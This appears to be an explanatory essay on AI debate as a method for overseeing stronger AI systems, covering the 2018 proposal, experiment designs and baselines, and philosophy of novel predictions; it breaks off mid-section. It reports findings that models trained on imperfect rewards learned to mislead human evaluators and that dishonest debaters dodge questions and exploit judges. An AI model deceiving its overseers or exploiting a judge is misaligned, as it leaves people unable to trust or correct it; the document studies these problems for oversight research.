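# Language-model debate experiments from 2022 to 2025 as tests of novel predictions

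## What is AI debate, and how is it tested?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who oversee them. Two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, reads the arguments and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. Language models, the programs that produce text in systems like ChatGPT, were then too weak to argue a case, so the three left most of the experiments to later researchers.

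### The supervision problem

Developers shape a language model's behavior partly through reward. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores come from people, researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. RLHF depends on scorers who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

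*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in late 2019, compares the difficulty of judging answers to hiring a physicist who is paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist has an incentive to give lazy, wrong answers whenever the layperson can't tell. An AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics would face the same incentive. Irving and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks. A person can't perform others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can recognize when they are done well. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find, so the person's score is no longer a reliable measure of whether the answer is correct.

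*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) showed this problem in practice. A model trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when it was wrong. Training with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test, led to much less of this. But a perfect reward requires an answer key, which supervisors who need help don't have.

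### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues wanted a second AI system to find the flaws that the supervisor would miss. Their simplest version has five rules:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
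5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent maximizes its own chance of winning.

The paper also suggests an instruction for the judge: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each agent chooses its own side. The proposal's central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, each agent should choose the truth because it is easier to defend.

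The paper's worked example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first agent, answers Alaska. The judge can't grade that answer alone without knowing whether somewhere better exists. Bob, the second agent, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans toward him. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches back to Alice. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks.

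The judge could have felt certain after Bob's first move, and again after Alice's objection, while missing a relevant fact both times. The debate therefore continues, even if the judge feels ready to decide, until one agent sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind and resigns.

The debaters left out a great deal, including Bali's beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers and the whole case for Hawaii. The full argument would be a tree in which every answer branches into objections and every objection into replies. If the debaters had ten sensible choices for each statement, a debate of six statements could run a million different ways, and the judge reads only one of them.

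One path can stand in for the whole tree because agents playing to win give their best available reply at every step. Alice would have used a stronger objection to Bali than the passport if there were one, so if the passport objection fails, the judge can infer that the unspoken objections were no better. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell which opening move is best, but can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players, and the result is evidence about the moves. The same inference explains a rule that would seem harsh in a debate between people. Alice loses if she answers Bali by switching to Hawaii, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska.

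All of this assumes strong play, because if an agent overlooks its best objection, the judge can infer little about the rest of the tree from the path the debate took. Irving and colleagues hoped to get strong play by training copies of one system against each other, as other researchers had done for Go. They also used an analogy with complexity theory to show how hard a question such a game could settle in principle.

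### Training time and answer time

The verdict in rule 4 is meant to serve as a reward. In a recent example, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model plays both roles. It solves a math problem as Alice and criticizes the solution as Bob. A weaker model, which training leaves unchanged, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. Alice's reward, *r*, is the share of votes for Alice, and Bob's is 1 − *r*, so if Alice gets six of the eight votes, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. Training then pushes the model toward whatever earned reward in each role. The researchers have an answer key, but in the debate runs they use it only to measure the results.

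Irving and colleagues note that, after training, one can skip the debate by stopping after rule 2 and taking the answer. *AI safety via debate*, OpenAI's 2018 post announcing the idea, calls debate “a way to get a training signal for complex goals.”

In debate at answer time, nobody learns from the verdict. Researchers instruct finished models (or people) to argue, show a judge the transcript, and count how often the judge chooses correctly. Most of the early experiments took this form because it is far cheaper than training debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call their own answer-time tests a proxy, since the theory offers guarantees only for debaters that have been fully trained against the judge. A good score at answer time shows that a judge can make use of a debate, but not that honesty would still win after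 long training, when debaters have had every chance to find the judge's weaknesses. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, raise this worry about their own experiment, where there may be winning dishonest strategies that the debaters never discovered.

The word "debate" also names an unrelated technique. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own until they converged, usually with three copies and two rounds. The aim is a better answer from the group, with no winner and no weaker party to inform. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of having several answers, and found that majority voting alone accounted for most of the gain. *Debate Helps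 Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes debate as a method of supervision from round-robin discussion followed by a vote, which has no judge. Results about discussion and voting therefore provide little evidence about whether a weak judge can supervise strong debaters.

### How to make a judge weaker than the debaters

In a test of debate, the judge must be unable to settle the question alone, but the experimenter must know the answer in order to score the verdict. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) built an agenda around sandwiching, a design in which the AI system's ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of experts who can check the outcome. Debate experiments usually replace the experts with an answer key, and they weaken the judge in one of two ways.

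The first is an information gap, in which the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot see. Irving and colleagues suggested this substitution of "knows more" for "thinks better," and in their first experiment they hid an image from the judge. Most of the early language experiments hide a story from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice reading questions about texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. The question writers read each text in full and wrote four answer options per question. Other people then tried each question with 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to answer. If most of them failed while readers without a time limit succeeded, the question went into the HARD subset, which holds 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. On a sample of HARD questions, the majority vote of new readers with unlimited time was right 89.1% of the time.

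Experimenters typically keep two of the four answer options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. They also favor the science fiction stories, because nobody can work out the plot of an unfamiliar story from general knowledge. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges began 91% of debates with confidence between 45% and 55%.

A judge who can't see the story needs some protection against invented evidence, which verified quotes provide. Irving and colleagues had warned that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. In the interface that Michael and colleagues built, passages copied word for word from the story appear highlighted, and a debater can quote at most 250 characters per turn. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a program that checks each quotation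 against the text and labels it verified or unverified, and they told judges to trust only the verified ones. The program checks only the wording, so a debater can still mislead the judge by quoting a true sentence.

The second way is a reasoning gap, where judge and debaters see the same material but the debaters are more capable. Barnes and colleagues used physics puzzles with human debaters who had studied the answers. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. Most people can't be sure of the answer even though they have all the information they need. With language models, the experimenter picks a strong model to debate and a weaker one to judge, and can measure the gap by having each solve the problems alone. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the debater solved 62.5% of a set of abstract visual puzzles and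 the judge solved 12.5%.

A reasoning gap between debaters and judge is closer to the situation debate is meant for. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues argue that superhuman systems will probably differ from people in mathematical skill, logic and creativity, as well as in what they have read. An information gap is easier to control, but a debater can close it with a single well-chosen quotation, which would not make the judge better at logic.

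### One question under three protocols

In an invented story, a lighthouse keeper puts out the lamp on a stormy night. A judge who has not read the story must decide why. Answer A, which is correct, is that he wanted to hide the harbor from a raiding ship. Answer B is that the oil had run out.

In direct answering, the judge sees the question and the two answers and chooses, with no help from anyone. Lamps run out of oil more often than raiders turn up, so many judges would pick B. (Where there is a reasoning gap and no hidden text, the judge gets the whole problem and works on it alone.)

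In consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser who has read the story. The experimenter assigns the adviser an answer, which is correct half the time. Suppose the adviser is assigned B. The adviser presents a verified quote that the oil can was empty by nine o'clock. The judge asks whether the keeper had any more oil, and the adviser replies that the story mentions none. Both statements are true. To get any further, the judge would have to think to ask how the can became empty.

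In debate, a second agent who has also read the story defends A and has good reason to bring up what the adviser left out. This agent quotes the line in which the keeper pours the last of the oil into the sea. B's defender then has to explain why a man short of oil would throw it away.

To keep the comparison fair, Khan and colleagues capped transcripts at 900 words over three rounds, which gave a consultant 300 words per round and each debater 150. They also ran every consultancy twice, once for each answer, and averaged the two scores. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores exactly 50%. To do better, the judge has to believe honest consultants more often than dishonest ones. For example, a judge who believes 90% of honest consultants and rejects 60% of dishonest ones scores 75%.

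Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model has learned to sound truthful and the scorer can't tell whether it is. Other researchers consider it too weak a baseline to compare with debate, and some prefer open consultancy, where the adviser argues for the answer it believes correct.

The debates in these tests also differ somewhat from the 2018 game. Experimenters usually assign the sides, so one debater always defends the correct answer and the other defends a wrong one. Because honest people also misread stories, Michael and colleagues dropped Irving and colleagues' expectation that a judge should automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie.

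### Chance and baselines

A judge who guesses at random between two answers, one of them correct, would have an expected accuracy of 50%, compared with 25% for QuALITY's original four options.

A score above 50% still doesn't show by itself that debate helped. Suppose judges score 80% after reading debates. The debates added 30 points if the judges score 50% by direct answering, but did harm if they score 85%. Harm is a real possibility with AI judges because a public-domain story may have been in their training data, and Khan and colleagues ran direct answering partly to check for this. They also gave some AI judges the full story to see how high a score could reasonably go. If those judges scored 90% and direct answering gave 50%, debate would have closed 30 points of a 40-point gap.

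In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ask each judge for an answer before and after the debate, and arrange for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. They can then count how many judges switched to a correct answer and how many switched to a wrong one. A single accuracy figure would combine these two effects.

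Accuracy has a further weakness when the AI system picks its own answer. Current models answer many questions truthfully without supervision, so a judge who simply agreed with the model could score very well without providing any oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes measuring how much more reward the agent gets for arguing for the true answer than for the false one. In the lighthouse example, this is the agent's reward for defending the raiders minus its reward for defending the empty can. If the two rewards are equal, training on the judge's verdicts gives the agent no incentive to prefer the true answer.

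## What makes a result a novel prediction?

If judges pick the right answer more often after a debate than they do alone, the result fits the central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. It also fits the much less interesting view that any extra information helps judges. How strongly the result supports the central claim depends on what the claim's supporters predicted beforehand and what everyone else expected.

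Philosophers of science distinguish between prediction and accommodation. A theory predicts a result if the result follows from it and nobody shaped the theory to fit, whereas it accommodates a result if somebody chose or adjusted the theory to fit what they already knew. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute over this view to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes would impress only "the ignorant vulgar."

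*The Paradox of Predictivism*, by Barnes, recounts a famous case in favor of Whewell's side. In 1819 Augustin Fresnel entered an essay on the wave theory of light in a competition at the French Academy. One of the judges, Poisson, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disk should have a bright spot at its center. This seemed absurd, but another physicist, Arago, tried the experiment and found the spot. Fresnel had not built his theory to produce it, and physicists who thought light consisted of particles had no reason to expect it.

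### The hard core and the protective belt

Few theories are tested as directly as Fresnel's was. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that we should judge a whole series of theories that share central claims. He called such a series a research programme. Its supporters have decided to keep the central claims, which he called the hard core. They are willing to change the supporting assumptions, or auxiliary hypotheses, which form a protective belt around the core.

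Lakatos's favorite example was Newton's physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, an astronomer can't predict what will appear in the night sky from the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation alone, but also needs the positions, masses and speeds of the planets. If a planet then appears somewhere other than predicted, the astronomer can conclude only that at least one of the laws or assumptions is false, and can keep Newton's laws by changing an assumption about the planets.

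Defending a theory against an anomaly by adding an assumption can work very well. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, Adams and Le Verrier supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be, and astronomers found Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its calculated orbit, but nobody found a planet that explained it. Lakatos counted 85 years from when astronomers accepted Mercury's orbit as an anomaly to when they accepted it as a refutation of Newton's theory, by which time they had Einstein's theory to replace it.

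Supporters can always save a programme's core by changing its belt, so Lakatos asked which changes are respectable. A programme is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some novel, unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if it fails either test. In his 1973 radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos gave Marxism as an example of degeneration. Marxists had predicted that the working class would become absolutely impoverished, and when living standards rose instead, they explained the rise with a theory of imperialism.

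People often dismiss such explanations as "ad hoc." Lakatos distinguished three senses of the phrase. To illustrate them, suppose judges in an experiment do no better with debates than without them, and the researchers say the judges were tired.

- The explanation is ad hoc in Lakatos's first sense if it has no new consequences. The judges were tired that day, and nothing follows about any other experiment.
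- It is ad hoc in his second sense if it has new consequences but nobody has confirmed any. The researchers say that shorter debates should help, and either nobody has tried them or they didn't help.
- A change can also succeed and still be ad hoc in his third sense, if it doesn't come from the programme's own plan for solving problems. Paying the judges double might raise their scores, but this has nothing to do with whether honest debaters can expose lies.

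An explanation that comes after the fact is acceptable if it leads to successful predictions. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013) gives an example from chemistry. Argon had no place in Mendeleev's periodic table, so chemists added a column for it. On its own, this change would have looked like a trick to save the table. But the new column led chemists to predict neon and other noble gases, which they soon found.

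Lakatos also warned against judging a programme quickly, because a young one may need decades before it predicts anything successfully, and one that has fallen behind may recover. He asked only for a public record of each rival programme's successes and failures. The historian Thomas Kuhn objected that a standard is worthless unless scientists can apply it at the time. Debate dates only from 2018, so by Lakatos's standard a few bad years could not show that the whole programme is degenerating, but one can still record which of its predictions came true.

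### Three accounts of novelty

In his early work, Lakatos followed Karl Popper, who held that a confirmation counts only if, without the theory, we would have expected something else to happen. Both considered a fact novel if nobody knew it when the theory was proposed. But this makes the strength of evidence depend on when the fact was discovered. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein's theory accounted for it, and few people think this made the success worthless.

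Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact counts as a novel prediction of a theory if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. On this account, called use-novelty, Mercury's orbit counts as a prediction of general relativity because Einstein had not used it. The drawback is that the strength of the evidence seems to depend on what the theorist was thinking. Barnes calls the assumption that such biographical facts matter "biographicalism" and points out that working scientists rarely know them.

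John Worrall reduced this difficulty by asking whether the theorist needed the fact, regardless of how the theorist actually used it. The wave theory of light, for example, does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can calculate it by shining the lamp through two slits and measuring the bright and dark bands. The bands must then agree with the wave theory plus that wavelength, because the physicist used them to calculate it. They support the wavelength only for someone who already accepts the wave theory. If the physicist then uses the same wavelength to correctly predict the pattern from a single slit, that pattern supports the wave theory itself.

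Researchers running a debate experiment also have to choose settings, such as how many rounds to run and how much text a debater may quote. If they adjust these on one set of questions until debate beats the baseline, they have learned which settings work on those questions. To test the central claim, they would have to keep the same settings and try new questions.

The third account, from Alan Musgrave in 1974, is that a result is novel for a theory if the best rival theory does not also predict it. Barnes rejects this as an account of predictivism because it makes the view trivially true, since evidence obviously counts for more when nothing else explains it. That objection is fair if the goal is an interesting philosophical thesis, but it matters less when the goal is to learn what an experiment showed, because a result that every rival also predicts gives no reason to choose between the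 theories.

The most useful standard for debate experiments combines Zahar's condition with Musgrave's. A novel prediction is a consequence that nobody used in building the theory and that rival views gave little reason to expect. Dates are still useful evidence because, as Douglas and Magnus observe, if a prediction came before the data, we can be sure the theorist did not use them, even when the theory is too loosely stated for Worrall's test.

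### Why prediction might count for more

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, asks the reader to imagine two people who assert the same sequence of 100 coin tosses. The first watches 99 tosses, reports the results and predicts that the next will be heads. The second writes down all 100 results before any toss, including heads for the last, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The people Maher asked gave heads on the last toss a probability of about one half in the first case and nearly one in the second.

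Maher takes the successful predictions as evidence of a reliable method. The chance of guessing 99 fair tosses correctly is about 1 in 630 billion billion billion, so even someone who first thought it extremely unlikely that anyone can foresee coin tosses should find luck the less likely explanation. Reciting results that are already known is not evidence of that ability.

Maher thinks that chemists reasoned in this way about Mendeleev, who in 1871 published a table of 62 known elements and predicted three more in detail. After chemists found two of the three, their confidence in the third rose sharply. The Royal Society gave Mendeleev a medal in 1882, four years before anyone found the third element. Maher argues that adding two elements to the 62 already known could hardly explain this change unless it mattered that Mendeleev had predicted them. Historians still disagree about whether his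 predictions or his orderly account of known elements did more to persuade chemists.

Marc Lange weakened the lesson of the coin example by changing the sequence of tosses. If the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads, we trust the person who watched them almost as much as the person who predicted them, because we can see the pattern ourselves and don't need a successful prediction as evidence that there is one.

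Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference to a common statistical error. Measurements contain random errors, so a curve that passes through every point has probably captured the errors along with the pattern, and will do badly on new points. Statisticians call this overfitting. One guard against it is the Akaike criterion, which scores a model as

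log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a wavy curve with ten parameters beats a straight line with two by 6 points on the first term. Its penalty is 8 points larger, so the straight line wins by 2. Someone who predicted new data successfully has probably not overfitted the old data. But if we know both models and can calculate both scores, Hitchcock and Sober see no further reason to care who predicted what.

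Peter Lipton's explanation is that theorists who already know a result can fudge their theory to fit it, perhaps without noticing how unnatural the fudging is. They can't do this when predicting a result they don't yet know. For example, eighteenth-century chemists who believed that burning substances gave off phlogiston had trouble explaining why some substances gained weight when burned, so some proposed that phlogiston had negative weight.

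Deborah Mayo argues that prediction matters only because it often goes with severe testing. A test is severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed it if false. Some hypotheses built to fit existing data easily meet this condition. A teacher who calculates the average of a class's exam scores builds the claim about the average entirely from the data, and the claim is still almost certainly right. Mayo contrasts this with a study that compared many features of infant care with many later traits and found some high correlations. With so many comparisons, chance alone would probably have produced a few.

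The same danger arises when researchers try many debate formats. If they test 20 formats that make no real difference, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to help, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to help. Readers need to know about the other 19 to judge how strong the evidence for the successful one is.

### The case against predictivism

John Maynard Keynes called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary." People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and Keynes thought that this reason supports the hypothesis and that the timing adds no further support.

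Colin Howson made the point with probabilities. Suppose that two theories start out equally likely, at 0.3 each. One predicts the result outright. The other has an adjustable number with ten equally likely values, only one of which fits. Each version of the adjustable theory therefore starts at 0.03. After the result comes in, both the rigid theory and the fitted version agree with it perfectly, but the rigid theory is still ten times as probable. This looks like a reward for prediction, though the calculation uses only the content of the theories and never mentions who knew what, or when. (The value of 0.3 and the ten settings are invented.)

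Robin Collins and David Harker argue that successful prediction is only a sign of a theory's other virtues, mainly its power to explain and unify. Someone who can see those virtues by inspecting the theory doesn't need the sign. Harker adds that the reputation of the theory's author might be just as good a sign. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that fitting a theory to known data has an advantage over prediction, because it leaves less reason to suspect that researchers manipulated the data to fit their theory.

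Many of these critics would accept weak predictivism, the view that prediction is a useful sign of something else that is valuable, but they deny strong predictivism, the view that prediction is valuable in itself. Douglas and Magnus take a position between the two. They think prediction has no value in itself, but that it guards against overfitting and fudging, shows that a theory can guide research, and is evidence that the people who made it have expertise. Nothing else does all of this at once. Scientists can also usually agree on whether a prediction came true, whereas they often disagree about which theory is simpler or explains more.

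The critics' best arguments assume a theory that can be stated in full and inspected, and debate isn't yet such a theory. Its mathematics describes ideal players, and applying it to real people reading transcripts, or to a small language model, requires informal assumptions. When a theory can't be fully inspected, the history of its predictions is worth knowing, for the reasons Douglas and Magnus give.

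### How much can one result show?

The critics and the defenders can both accept the arithmetic of Bayes' theorem. To update one's confidence in a theory after seeing a result, one multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × Pr(result if the theory is true) ÷ Pr(result if the theory is false).

All the numbers in the following comparison are invented. Both predictions start from a confidence of 50% in the theory.

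| | Safe prediction | Risky prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the result if the theory is true | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Probability of the result if the theory is false | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Confidence if the result occurs | 53% | 78% |
| Confidence if it doesn't occur | 33% | 27% |

The safe prediction is more probable under the theory than the risky one, but its success adds almost no support because the result was likely anyway. It would take about eleven independent successes of safe predictions to match one success of a risky prediction, so a long list of confirmations can be weaker evidence than a single surprising result. The failure of a safe prediction can still be strong evidence against the theory.

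In a debate experiment, a safe prediction might be that judges who can't see a story will do better after reading quotes from it than without any information, since almost everybody would expect that. It is riskier to predict that judges will choose more accurately as both debaters get better at winning votes, because a sceptic might expect better debaters to be better at misleading people.

Repeated attempts make a prediction less risky. Suppose researchers try up to five designs of an experiment and stop when they get the result they want. If the attempts are independent, a false theory with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. For a true theory with a 70% chance on each attempt, the overall chance is more than 99%. The likelihood ratio for a success falls from 3.5 to about 1.5.

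### Failed theory or failed design?

Unlike the theories in these examples, debate is a proposal for building something. When an experiment fails, the central claim may be false, but the debaters may also have been unskilled, the judges careless or the rules badly chosen. Most of the early experiments used debaters that had not been trained against the judge, so supporters could attribute almost any failure to the lack of training.

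The claim that some workable form of debate exists is especially hard to refute. Lakatos mentions a statement of the same logical form: "There exists a substance which can turn all metals into gold." No failed experiment can disprove it, because a substance no one has tried yet might work. To make the claim about debate testable, its supporters have to name the rules, debaters and judges with which they expect debate to work.

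Researchers are sometimes right to blame their equipment for a result that contradicts a prediction. In 1919, British astronomers measured how far the sun bends starlight, and one set of photographs from Brazil seemed to contradict Einstein. The astronomers set those photographs aside because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends the decision because one can check whether a mirror is damaged without assuming that Einstein was right. The philosopher Robert Hudson doubts that the evidence of damage was good enough. A researcher who blames the judges for a failed debate experiment could likewise show, for example, that the judges had misunderstood the rules in practice rounds.

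If a debate experiment's failure can be excused because the debaters were unskilled, then a success with equally unskilled debaters is also limited evidence for the central claim. It would be inconsistent to count successes as support for the claim while blaming failures on the implementation.

### Four questions for every outcome

1. Was it stated before the data? A dated paper or a registered plan is the best evidence. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly collects data, fits her theory to them and then announces a "prediction" that she already knows will succeed. Honest researchers can do something similar by accident, when they remember a vague hope as a firm expectation.

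2. How specific was the statement? Halley calculated when his comet would return and in which part of the sky. "Debate will help" would be true of a gain of one point or of forty, over any baseline and for any kind of judge. A useful prediction names the judges, the comparison and the direction of the difference, and if possible its size.

3. Would a sceptic have expected the result too? The answer depends on the sceptic. Someone who thinks that judges benefit only from the information debaters pass on would expect debate to help when the judge can't see the text, and to do little when everybody sees the same problem. Someone who thinks that eloquence beats truth would expect skilled debaters to do harm.

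4. Was the design adjusted after earlier failures? Adjustment is a normal part of engineering, and Lakatos would call it progressive if it led to new successes. But the result that guided the adjustment cannot also serve as an independent test of it. For that, researchers have to fix the new design and try it on questions, debaters or judges that played no part in the repair.

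## What did the debate programme predict before 2022?

Most of the ideas that later experiments could test come from a few texts published between 2018 and 2020. Their authors usually distinguished between what they believed, what they hoped and what only an experiment could settle. This distinction matters because a hope that comes true is weaker evidence of foresight than an assertion that could have been wrong but proved right.

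### Assertions and hopes in the 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues made one central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and immediately added that its truth in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it holds, they hoped for three more things:

- When each agent plays its best strategy against the other (a Nash equilibrium, in game theory), both try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.
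- Training copies of one system against each other can find something close to this equilibrium and stay there.
- Agents trained by debate are about as capable as agents trained without any safety measures.

They saw that the second hope could fail. Both agents might become honest, forget how to expose lies because neither tells any, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again. They also knew that real agents would only get close to their best strategy. They hoped such agents would still be honest, but called this hope "far from a solid argument."

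The proposal also contains several conditions for success. The judge must be able to check some of the evidence. The debaters must be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. The judge's opinion must also settle by the end of the debate. If each new statement still reverses it, the method isn't working. Researchers can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement.

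Irving and colleagues were less sure about judges who start with a false belief. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, a tendency that psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. Skilled debaters might learn to reduce the bias or to exploit it, and the proposal leaves open which is easier. (Carro and colleagues put the question to a test in 2026.)

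### Why extra rounds should help

In the theoretical case for debate, a fast, error-free computer program stands in for the human judge, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. "Fast" means that the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems it can solve alone form the class P. If an agent may first show it something to check, such as a completed sudoku, it can settle the problems in the class NP.

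Now let Alice make a statement *x* and Bob reply with *y*, after which the program *H* gives its verdict. Alice can win if

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(question, *x*, *y*) = yes.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every." In complexity theory, the polynomial hierarchy ranks problems by how many of these alternating phrases they need, with P at level 0 and NP at level 1. A debate of *n* statements corresponds to level *n*. (Irving and colleagues count each statement as a round here, but a round in later experiments usually includes a statement from each debater.) If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

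Their example of counting primes shows how a long debate helps a weak judge. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice says there are 173, and that 97 of them are below 512. The second number is correct, so she has overstated the count in the upper half, and Bob points to that half. Alice must then split it in two and give a count for each part. They repeat this until, after ten halvings in total, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. The judge doesn't have to count all the primes, which would be impossible for the judge to do over a much larger range.

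Each additional statement should therefore let the same judge settle questions it couldn't settle before, provided that the levels of the hierarchy differ, which nobody has proved. Longer debates don't always lead to better verdicts, though, because a question that two statements can settle gains nothing from eight more, and a person, unlike *H*, can lose track of the argument. Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only." For human judges, they support at most the prediction that extra rounds should help on questions that need a long chain of objections and replies. This prediction is loose, because if extra rounds made no difference, supporters could say that the questions were too easy to need them.

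### A test with handwritten digits

The only formal experiment in the proposal used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize digits from a few randomly chosen pixels.

In the debate, an honest player claims the true digit and a liar claims another. They take turns revealing pixels, and the judge picks whichever of the two digits seems more likely. Neither player can misreport a pixel, but the liar can choose pixels that make a 4 look like a 9. The liar can try all nine wrong digits on each image, and the honest player must beat every one.

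| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar names a digit first | Debate, liar names no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

Much of the gain depended on the rule that both sides state their answers in advance. Without that rule, the liar won if the judge made any wrong guess, and the gain with four pixels fell from 37 points to about 12 (last column).

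The players were very strong because a search program tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge. Their play was probably closer to the theoretical ideal than in most later experiments with language. But random pixels are a weak baseline. A single helpful player choosing all six pixels might also have beaten them, but Irving and colleagues report no such comparison. They published the result together with the central claim, so it can't count as an advance prediction.

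Hiding the image from the judge simulated a gap in ability between judge and debaters. Irving and colleagues suggested doing the same with text, by hiding a Wikipedia page from the judge and letting the debaters reveal one word of it. Later researchers who hid stories from their judges were therefore following a plan from 2018, not retreating to an easier test after failing a harder one. But nobody had shown that success with hidden information would carry over to cases where the judge could see everything but reasoned less well than the debaters.

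### People in place of machines

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell urged researchers not to wait for better language models. They suggested that people could play the debaters as well as the judge, and that social scientists could design the experiments.

Irving and Askell also made a riskier suggestion than anything in the original proposal. They described debate as an amplifier that would help judges above some threshold of ability reach better answers than they could alone, but would strengthen the biases of weaker judges. They presented this as an intuition and didn't say where the threshold was. But it implies that debate should sometimes do harm, which few people would expect of a method that merely gives judges more information.

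Much of the article is about how an experiment could succeed for the wrong reasons. If a debater can prove the answer within the word limit, the experiment doesn't test whether an exchange of arguments helps. People may also give themselves away when they lie. In an informal game where two debaters argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, the honest player usually won. Irving and Askell did not trust this result, because a judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and a human liar would struggle to keep up, while an AI system might not.

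They also tried a few debates between experts in computer science. In one, even the layperson present throughout believed the liar, because they had misunderstood the question. In a later debate, a judge could ask questions, and all the judges who read the transcript identified the honest expert. With so few debates, the improvement could easily be due to chance or to the choice of question.

Later in 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI set a more demanding target. They wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. They were not forecasting that debate would achieve this, and their early free-form debates were unreliable even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and exploited ambiguous words, so the researchers introduced stricter rules. One was a form of cross-examination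 in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no access to anything said since then, so it can't adjust its answer to suit the current argument.

They had also tried hiding a text from the judge, but preferred physics problems because their concepts are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. They planned two baselines for their early experiments: the judge's answer without help, and the judge's answer after reading one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The second resembles consultancy, except that the judge asks no questions.

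### When truth wins in a simple model

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled the world as a long list of facts, some of which determine the answer to a question. Each debater reveals one fact per round. The judge updates correctly on every fact but stops listening after *N* rounds. The debaters never lie, because the judge could check a disputed fact and punish the liar.

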